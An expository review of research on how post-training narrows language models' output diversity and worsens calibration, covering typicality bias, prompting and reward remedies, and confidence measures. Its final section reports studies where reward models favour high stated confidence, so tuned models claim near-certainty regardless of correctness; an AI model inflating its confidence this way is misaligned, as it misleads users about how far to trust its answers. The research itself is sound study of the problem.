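An exponent above 1 shifts probability from rare answers to common ones, much as lowering the temperature does. If the starting model tells a familiar joke three times as often as an equally good but less familiar one, training on unbiased raters' preferences would leave the ratio at 3 to 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1.

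To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When an answer's typicality relative to the other answer rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

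This is good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but the bias may be smaller than it looks. Clear, relevant answers probably score higher on both probability and helpfulness, and matching answers for correctness doesn't remove that overlap. The estimate of α also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 into the exponent won't predict how much diversity a model will lose.

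In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four preference datasets. The effect also appeared in a dataset labelled by GPT-4 rather than by people. It was weakest for human comparisons of Reddit summaries, at 52 to 56 per cent. Kirk and colleagues found a clear loss of diversity after RLHF on the same kind of data, so typicality bias is unlikely to be the whole cause.

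### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* is also the name of a prompting method. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and the most typical list of jokes contains several different ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a range of commercial and open models, with 30 answers per prompt however they asked. The table shows average embedding distance as a percentage, and quality marks out of 100 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

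| Task | Diversity: one answer | Diversity: list of five | Diversity: five with probabilities | Quality: one answer | Quality: five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 |

The new prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Quality fell slightly on average, but more in smaller models. For example, the quality score of GPT-4.1 mini's stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4. Human raters also found the answers more varied, especially the jokes.

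A plain request for a list of five answers produced 59 to 89 per cent of the full gain, depending on the task. This is unsurprising, because a model writing five jokes in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them.

The probabilities themselves seem to carry some information. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, then compared the results with how often each state appeared as an answer in a large body of web text. The models' stated probabilities matched those frequencies much better than plain lists or repeated single answers did, but this was only one simple question.

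In the test on Tülu 3 70B, changing the prompt recovered a little over half of the diversity that post-training had removed. The base model had a diversity score of 22.5 per cent. After DPO, the model scored 5.3 per cent when asked for single answers. Asking for five answers with probabilities raised the score to about 15 per cent, two thirds of the base model's.

### Whether a stronger KL penalty helps

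The formula suggests a simpler remedy, raising β to keep the tuned model closer to its more varied starting point. The two experiments that tried this found opposite effects on diversity. Kirk and colleagues found that raising β made summaries of the same post even more alike. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 when training Gemma 2B, and diversity increased while the reward-model score fell.

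Sun and colleagues used a much smaller model and sampled 10 answers per prompt instead of 16. They also compared only two values of β, so chance differences between runs could have influenced their result.

The values of β are not directly comparable either, because each experiment trained its own reward model. The formula depends only on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The same β may therefore be a weaker penalty with one reward model than with another.

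This matters because diversity doesn't always rise with β. Suppose the starting model gives a common answer 90 per cent of the time and a rare one 10 per cent, and the rare one earns 0.22 more reward:

| β | Common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 increases diversity, but raising it to 0.2 reduces it again. The two experiments may have covered different parts of such a curve, but this is only a conjecture, and it leaves one result unexplained. A very high β would keep a model close to the SFT model, yet Kirk and colleagues' SFT model was more varied than their RLHF models. Their RLHF training may have stopped far from the ideal solution.

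The KL penalty also combines two different pressures:

−KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = H( π ) + Σ π(y) · log π₀(y)

The first term, the entropy H(π), rewards the model for spreading its probability widely. The second rewards it for giving answers that were likely under the starting model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that the combined penalty gives too much weight to majority opinions, and proposes weighting the two terms separately. Models trained this way produced more varied wording and meaning, and were more accurate on hard problems when allowed several attempts. Developers may therefore get better results from adjusting the two weights separately than from looking for the right β.

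### Rewarding variety during training

If the reward causes the narrowing, changing the reward should reduce it. Sun and colleagues added a bonus for novelty. A small network predicts how each new token will change a numerical representation of the text, and its prediction error becomes the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the network gets better at predicting a kind of text, and it applies only when the model picks a token other than its most probable one.

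On Reddit summaries, the bonus raised the share of distinct word sequences by 15 to 40 per cent over ordinary RLHF, across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It closed 8 to 51 per cent of the gap between RLHF and SFT in variety of wording, but only 6 to 18 per cent of the gap in variety of meaning. The models seem to have learned to rephrase an idea more than to find new ones.

The reward-model score did not fall for any of the summary models, and on general instructions it changed by between −0.03 and +0.11. Training used the same reward model, so its score is not an independent measure of quality, but GPT-4 also rated all four models slightly higher on a separate set of conversations.

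*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that directly rewards differences in meaning. Darling samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to identify which ones mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two thirds of its score. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

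They compared Darling with three alternatives on the same 10,000 user prompts, starting from Llama models that had already been through post-training. The first was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, with a reward for quality alone. The second was GRPO with higher rewards for improbable answers. The third was a version of DPO called DivPO, which takes the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred one and the least unusual answer as the rejected one. Quality in the table is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, adjusted for length:

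| Further training | 8B: quality | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: quality | 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Quality alone | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Higher rewards for improbable answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | not tested | not tested |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Rewarding quality alone cut the 8B model's distinct answers by more than half. Favouring improbable answers, which works against typicality bias, restored some of them but lowered quality by 3 to 4 points. DivPO preserved most of the variety, but its win rate was 5 points lower than with quality-only training. The comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO, so it can't separate the effect of the choice of pairs from the effect of the change of algorithm.

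Darling had the best results on both measures, probably because trying different answers during training helped the model find better ones. Li and colleagues also changed how the algorithm scales rewards, so the diversity term may not account for all of the improvement.

The benchmark scores may miss some of the drawbacks of Darling training. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asked for the name of one shop for a leather wallet and said that an explanation was unnecessary. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it named three different shops in four attempts but added a long justification each time. The variety was useful, but the model no longer did quite what the user had asked.

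GX-Chen and colleagues tried to correct the objective without measuring diversity. Their method takes the answers that score above a chosen threshold and raises the reward of the rare ones just enough to cancel the advantage of the common ones. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness.

The results on open-ended questions were less clear. With Qwen3 1.7B, two versions of the method averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training. Their answers scored higher than GRPO's on an independent reward model, but embedding distance did not improve. GRPO had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little lost variety to restore.

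These experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve quality without making a model more repetitive, provided that the reward takes variety into account.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

A model that gives one opinion by default may still argue for another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this ability survives training on one-sided data. They used questions about everyday decisions with two options, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

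The models' default opinion changed first. Under SFT, they chose the trained side on nearly every new question early in the first pass through the data. At first, they could still answer from either side when instructed. As training continued, they became harder to steer, until they chose the trained side whichever one the prompt asked for. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and on topics left out of training. For the same number of training steps, a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer.

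The effect appeared more slowly in free-form answers. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

Developers could train less aggressively, but that would also weaken the behaviour they want. Dierking and colleagues propose another penalty, which applies when the mix of opinions across a model's answers differs from a target the developer chooses. In theory, this changes how often each opinion appears but not the relative probabilities of answers that express the same opinion. In two preliminary tests, the model learned to favour one side of a rewarded value while its opinions on a second value moved closer to the target mix.

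Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models were refusing to take the other side or could no longer tell which answer belonged to it. They described one side of a value and asked which option expressed it. On questions where steering failed, the models usually failed this test too, so refusal explained only a small share of the cases.

They then briefly trained Llama models that could barely be steered to match options to sides. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained opinions. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering prompts, which may have helped. Even so, a few updates could hardly have taught the models six cultural values from scratch, so most of the knowledge they needed was probably still in the weights.

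The training data was far more one-sided than a normal preference dataset, so released models are unlikely to lose this much. But the experiment shows that training may not have erased a view even when prompting fails to bring it out. Some lost variety comes back with a better prompt, as it did in Tülu 3, and some may need further training.

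## The claim that RLHF ruins calibration

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to its answer, which can differ from the certainty it expresses in words.

Training that concentrates probability on a few answers, as preference tuning often does, could easily make a model overconfident. In 2023 OpenAI reported that post-training had made GPT-4's calibration much worse, and many people have since treated this as a known side effect of RLHF. Experiments on open models confirm that post-training usually makes models overconfident. But SFT alone can cause this, and the harm from preference tuning depends on the starting model and the length of training.

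### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide, and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · | accₘ − confₘ |

where

- nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers;
- accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are right;
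- confₘ is the average confidence of the answers in the bin.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 per cent are right, and 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence, of which 55 per cent are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

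A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. A model that chooses among four options at random and gives each a probability of 25 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found something close to this in Pythia, a family of eight open base models. All eight scored barely above chance on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but the ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident in their guesses.

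The ECE also depends on which probabilities researchers include. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 97 per cent and each of the three other options 1 per cent, but is right only 70 per cent of the time. If researchers count only the chosen answers, as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) does, the ECE is 0.27. If they count all four options, it is 0.135, because the gap for each rejected option is only 0.09. The same model can therefore have half the ECE in one study that it has in another.

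### The GPT-4 plot

The claim became famous through a pair of charts in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI tested the base and post-trained models on a subset of MMLU and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. The charts show how often the options in each confidence bin were correct. The base model's results lay almost exactly on the diagonal for perfect calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The post-trained model's ECE was 0.074.

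GPT-4's average exam score barely changed in post-training, so improved accuracy is unlikely to justify much extra confidence. But the charts compare a base model with a post-trained one, so any part of post-training, or a change in prompt format, could be responsible for the difference. The charts also cover only multiple-choice questions, where the model answers with a single letter.

### Six open models with and without the chat template

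Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models and separated the effect of the chat template from that of the weights. They gave each tuned model MMLU questions twice, once in its template and once in the plain format they used for the base model:

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned, template | ECE: base | ECE: tuned, no template | ECE: tuned, template |
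|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model and less well calibrated. On average, the ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 without the template and to 0.220 with it, so about five sixths of the increase came from changes to the weights. But the template accounted for roughly half of the increase in the two Llama models and almost none in Qwen3 4B.

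The tuned Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42 per cent of the questions and had an ECE of 0.42, which means it gave nearly every answer a probability close to 100 per cent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but values this high make sense only if it covers the chosen answer alone. GPT-4's ECE did cover all four options, so the gap between it and these models is smaller than it looks.

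This is strong evidence that post-training harms calibration on multiple-choice questions, and that the chat format isn't the only cause. It doesn't show which stage of post-training is responsible.

### The case against SFT

Zhu and colleagues measured calibration at separate training stages and concluded that SFT caused the damage. They trained LLaMA 7B on one of two sets of example answers, having cut the sets to the same size. One was Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. The other was OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They tested the models on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU.

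Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. One pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU, perhaps because the model had learned to follow the instructions, but further passes made it worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because it lacks variety, since its answers are much more similar in meaning than OpenAssistant's.

They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model, with a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. The ECE did not rise significantly, even after three passes through the data. This was a weak test, though, because the starting model was already badly calibrated and had less room to get worse. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their SFT experiments, LoRA had often kept the increase in ECE from further training to around 0.001. The result therefore shows only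 that light RLHF does little further harm to an overconfident model's calibration, and a well-calibrated model might still be harmed.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, tested RLHF from two starting points, both based on the same LLaMA 7B. One was the base model, and the other had first been through SFT on 12,379 examples from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. Their measure was the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins. Taking the square root gives a typical gap in percentage points:

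| Starting model | Error before RLHF | Error after RLHF | Typical gap before | Typical gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base LLaMA 7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 15 points | 13 points |
| After SFT on Dolly | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 9 points | 10 points |

SFT improved calibration here, but Alpaca had harmed it in the same base model. RLHF then improved calibration from one starting point and worsened it from the other.

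The improvement is weak evidence about RLHF that works, because training from the base model did not significantly raise the reward. Training from the SFT model did raise it, so the second row is more informative, but a one-point change is small. This measure also gives a bin with a handful of answers the same weight as one with thousands.

### The case against preference tuning

SFT cannot be the only cause of the miscalibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's RLHF models appeared miscalibrated, even though Anthropic's pipeline at the time had no SFT stage with human-written answers.

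In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute poor calibration to what they call preference collapse, in which RLHF and DPO make a model favour one answer far more strongly than people do. They argue that this preference for one answer carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

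The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how training could make a model overconfident. Suppose a calibrated base model gives answer A a probability of 60 per cent and answer B 40 per cent, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.1. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e, from 1.5 to about 4.1, which raises its probability to 80 per cent. If the difference in score adds no new information about which answer is correct, A will still be right only 60 per cent of the time on questions like this.

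The explanation is plausible, but the models Xiao and colleagues studied are weak evidence for it. They chose four tuned models, with ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20, partly because they were poorly calibrated. They passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which did reasonably well in their tests. They also describe one of the four, Vicuna 7B, as an RLHF model, but Mukobi and colleagues list Vicuna among models made by SFT. Vicuna's ECE of 0.14 is therefore better evidence against SFT than against preference tuning.

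Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured each stage of Tülu 3 8B directly. They asked 22,267 short factual questions and called an answer confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column follows from their figures:

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
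| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258 answers) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621 answers) | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% (852 answers) | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose at every stage. DPO added the most, 363 of the 789 new ones, while SFT caused the largest proportional increase, quadrupling them. But the model also gave many more confident answers that were right. As a share of all confident answers, errors rose about equally at SFT and DPO, and less at RLVR. From the base model to the final one, the number of confident errors rose nearly fourteenfold, while their share of confident answers roughly tripled.

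The threshold of 0.95 is also less strict than it sounds. A three-token answer that averages 0.95 per token has an overall probability of only 0.86, so a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong on more than 5 per cent of its confident answers. The exact counts are uncertain too, because Huang and colleagues report between 23 and 63 confident errors for the same base model in different tables. Their results also conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

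The figures for Zephyr, a second model family, are inconclusive. Confident errors rose from 13 after SFT to 655 after DPO, but the typical answer also grew from about 10 tokens to 30 or more. In a full sentence, ordinary words that the model could have replaced with others lower the average probability, regardless of the model's confidence in the fact itself.

Another of their experiments isolates preference tuning better. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct further with DPO, making up to ten passes through the same preference data. The number of confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,630 in the first pass, but reached 2,409 after eight. Between the first pass and the tenth, the ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.41 and accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 per cent.

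Huang and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which keeps pushing the preferred and rejected answers further apart, though less strongly as the gap grows. When they capped the gap, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain, accuracy stayed at 47.6 per cent and the ECE after ten passes was 0.36. The cap prevented only part of the increase in ECE, so the widening gap may not be the whole explanation.

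Developers seldom make ten passes through their preference data, so the result for one pass is closer to normal practice. It agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a modest amount of preference tuning makes an already overconfident model only slightly more so. The effect can be larger when tuning starts from an SFT checkpoint with no earlier preference tuning. In one such Llama 3.1 model, DPO increased confident errors by 29 per cent, from 102 to 132.

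The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. SFT on a small, uniform dataset can cause most of the overconfidence before preference tuning begins, whereas preference tuning can harm calibration more in a model that is well calibrated after SFT. The choice of measure also adds to the disagreement, because the number of confident errors can multiply while the average gap between confidence and accuracy changes much less.

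### Why pretraining should produce calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why base models are calibrated and why preference tuning might change that. The theory covers free-form answers as well as multiple-choice letters. A model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to its confidence in the fact. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sample 50 answers and group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70 per cent.

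Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70 per cent on a certain kind of question, but is right only 60 per cent of the time. The part of its loss that depends on this choice is

−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60 per cent, the loss would be

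−0.6 · ln 0.6 − 0.4 · ln 0.4 = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings, with its confidence matching its accuracy, if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement the model can easily learn. To adjust its confidence in Paris, a model has to change the probabilities from the first word onwards, before it has settled on any wording, so it must be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. That should be easy when the question asks for a capital city and hard when it requires a long calculation.

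To test this, they trained small LoRA add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5 on school arithmetic, with three styles of answer. Calibration was better when the add-on predicted the distribution well, which matches the theory.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise reward, which can conflict with calibration. Suppose answer A has a 60 per cent chance of being right, answer B has a 40 per cent chance, and a right answer earns one point. A model that answers A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time is calibrated, and earns 0.52 points on average. A model that always answers A earns 0.60. Maximising reward therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence in the better guess. A KL penalty limits this shift but doesn't restore the link between confidence and accuracy, and DPO's loss doesn't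 create that link either. Preference tuning doesn't necessarily ruin calibration, but in theory there is no reason to expect calibration to survive it.

The theory depends on the loss on new text, not on the training examples, so it is compatible with the harm that Alpaca caused even though SFT uses cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on new images has started to rise. Three passes through a small set of similar answers could easily have the same effect on a language model, which would explain why calibration got worse with each pass.

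### Testing the theory on tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

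Comparing three checkpoints built on Mistral 7B is more useful for identifying which training stage harms calibration. The base and SFT models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was trained from the SFT model. This is good evidence that preference tuning can damage calibration in free-form answers, though it comes from one model family and doesn't test RLHF with a reward model. Confidence here is the share of samples that agree, so any loss of output diversity raises it and makes the model overconfident unless its accuracy also rises.

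Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration over meanings, so preference tuning shouldn't be blamed for all the miscalibration of a model that reasons before it answers. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. On school arithmetic, their most common answer was almost always correct, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. The theory predicts miscalibration here, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer before doing so.

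An experiment by Mukobi and colleagues also suggests that the training objective matters. Their SuperHF method uses the same reward model as their RLHF, but has the model write several answers and then learn to imitate the best one, with a cross-entropy loss and a KL penalty. RLHF slightly raised the SFT model's calibration error, while SuperHF lowered it from 0.0081 to 0.0050 and achieved a higher reward. They suggest that the supervised loss is responsible. The two methods also apply the KL penalty differently, so the loss may not explain the whole gap, but learning from preferences evidently doesn't have to make calibration worse.

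### Restoring calibration

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce without retraining the model. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one option 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each, setting T to 2 changes these to about 77 per cent and 8 per cent each. The options stay in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

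Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple temperature adjustment made their RLHF models fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. One would expect this if preference tuning had mostly exaggerated the base model's preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' typicality-bias formula, for example, tuning raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β when answers are equally good, and a temperature of 1 + α/β would exactly reverse that.

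But a low ECE after temperature scaling doesn't prove that a model's confidence is informative. Suppose a model gives every answer 97 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time. A temperature that lowered its confidence to 70 per cent on every answer could bring its ECE near zero, but users still couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) provide more direct evidence that useful information survives. They found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were correct.

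Temperature scaling was only partly successful on the four models that Xiao and colleagues studied. They compared it with a short round of further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. These are the ECEs on 2,000 other questions from the same benchmarks:

| Model | Original | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
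| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

A single temperature removed 42–60 per cent of the error. Fine-tuning removed more, and lowered the ECE on a held-out science benchmark from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07. Accuracy rose slightly on both sets of questions. When GPT-4 compared general answers from the fine-tuned and original models, it preferred the fine-tuned version in 46–62 per cent of cases, so fine-tuning didn't noticeably undo the benefits of preference tuning. But fine-tuning on correct answers could have taught the models when to be confident, so this result is weaker evidence than the temperature result that preference tuning had preserved the original information.

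Another method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (Luo and colleagues, 2025, as described by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues), adjusts a tuned model's confidence using its base model's confidence as a guide. It doesn't need questions with known answers. The base model's confidence is a sensible guide only when both models choose the same answer, because otherwise it applies to a different answer from the one the user will see.

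This kind of repair uses information from the base model, which the tuned model may or may not have kept. It also requires access to both models and their probabilities, which outside users of most commercial assistants don't have.

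## What tuned models say about their own confidence

Few users see the probability that a model assigns to its answer. Most can only ask the model how sure it is, and it replies with a number or a phrase such as "very likely". This stated confidence is text that the model has learned to write, so training can change it without changing the probabilities.

Preference tuning can raise stated confidence. Researchers have found that reward models are biased towards high confidence scores, and that training with these reward models leads a model to claim near-certainty about almost everything. But this happened when the training prompts asked for a confidence score, and ordinary preference tuning had a much smaller effect.

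### Stated confidence as a remedy

In 2023 stated confidence looked like a way around the damage that tuning had done to probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five tuned models on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. Commercial models often hid their token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. They compared this with the probability a model stated when asked for its best guess, or for its best four guesses with a probability for each. These are the expected calibration errors (ECEs), averaged over the three tests:

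| Model | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, but asking for a single guess produced less than a third of the average improvement. The rest came from asking for four guesses, perhaps because a model is less likely to rate its top guess as certain after writing three alternatives.

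The comparison also somewhat favored stated confidence, because post-training inflates the agreement among a model's samples. Tian and colleagues did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so their results can't show whether tuning made stated confidence better or worse.

Measured calibration also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that gives 95 per cent confidence every time will look well calibrated on an easy test but badly calibrated on a hard one. With one guess, GPT-4's ECE was 0.02 on trivia and 0.35 on common misconceptions. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The larger ones had ECEs near zero on multiple-choice medical questions, but all twelve had ECEs between 0.49 and 0.84 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

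### Stated confidence before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the missing comparison with base models. They used the same six open models whose token probabilities had become less well calibrated after tuning. For each question from the MMLU benchmark, they presented the four options one at a time as the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models replied with a percentage or with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". These are the average ECEs:

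| Form of reply | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

All six tuned models did worse than their base versions on both measures, with or without the template. Changes to the weights account for about 70 per cent of the average increase, and the template accounts for the rest.

These ECEs are much higher than those of Tian and colleagues, partly because of the set-up. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gave every option 100 per cent confidence would score 0.75. The tuned models were not quite that overconfident, but their confidence in the four options added up to between 198 and 315 per cent, depending on how they expressed it, when it should add up to 100. The test therefore mostly shows that tuned models give too much confidence to answers they are shown.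 Their confidence in their own best guess might be more accurate.

The two studies are compatible, because a tuned model's stated confidence can be more accurate than its probabilities and still less accurate than its base version's would have been. Neither study shows which stage of post-training is responsible.

### Reward models that favour high scores

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined the reward model as a possible cause of overconfidence. It first compared two public pairs of models, Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF and Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the preference-tuned versions gave scores near the top more often than the SFT versions.

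One experiment added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers in RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. When reward models compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this line, they consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer had a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer far more often than they did without scores.

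All the reward models tested had this bias, to varying degrees. It was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score. Preference datasets seldom contain such scores, so the reward models had probably generalised from a preference for confident answers.

To test whether the bias affects a model in training, Leng and colleagues ran RLHF on SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 20,480 prompts. One run used ordinary prompts. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, and the reward model judged the answer and score together.

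Two further runs used the same confidence prompts but corrected the reward. The first correction trains the reward model a little more, on copies of each answer with high and low scores. It learns to prefer the high score on the better answer of a pair and the low score on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and removes the score from the answer before judging it. The reward then becomes

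r = r̂ + 2 · ( r̂ − r̄ ) · ( s − 0.5 )

where

- r̂ is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence line;
- r̄ is a running average of recent rewards;
- s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A stated confidence of 90 per cent brings a bonus of 0.8 if the answer scores one point above the average and a penalty of 0.8 if it scores one point below.

The next table gives Llama's averages over six tests in which it had to answer without reasoning first. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

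| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| RLHF, ordinary prompts | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| RLHF, confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| Confidence prompts, corrected reward model | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| Confidence prompts, corrected reward calculation | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

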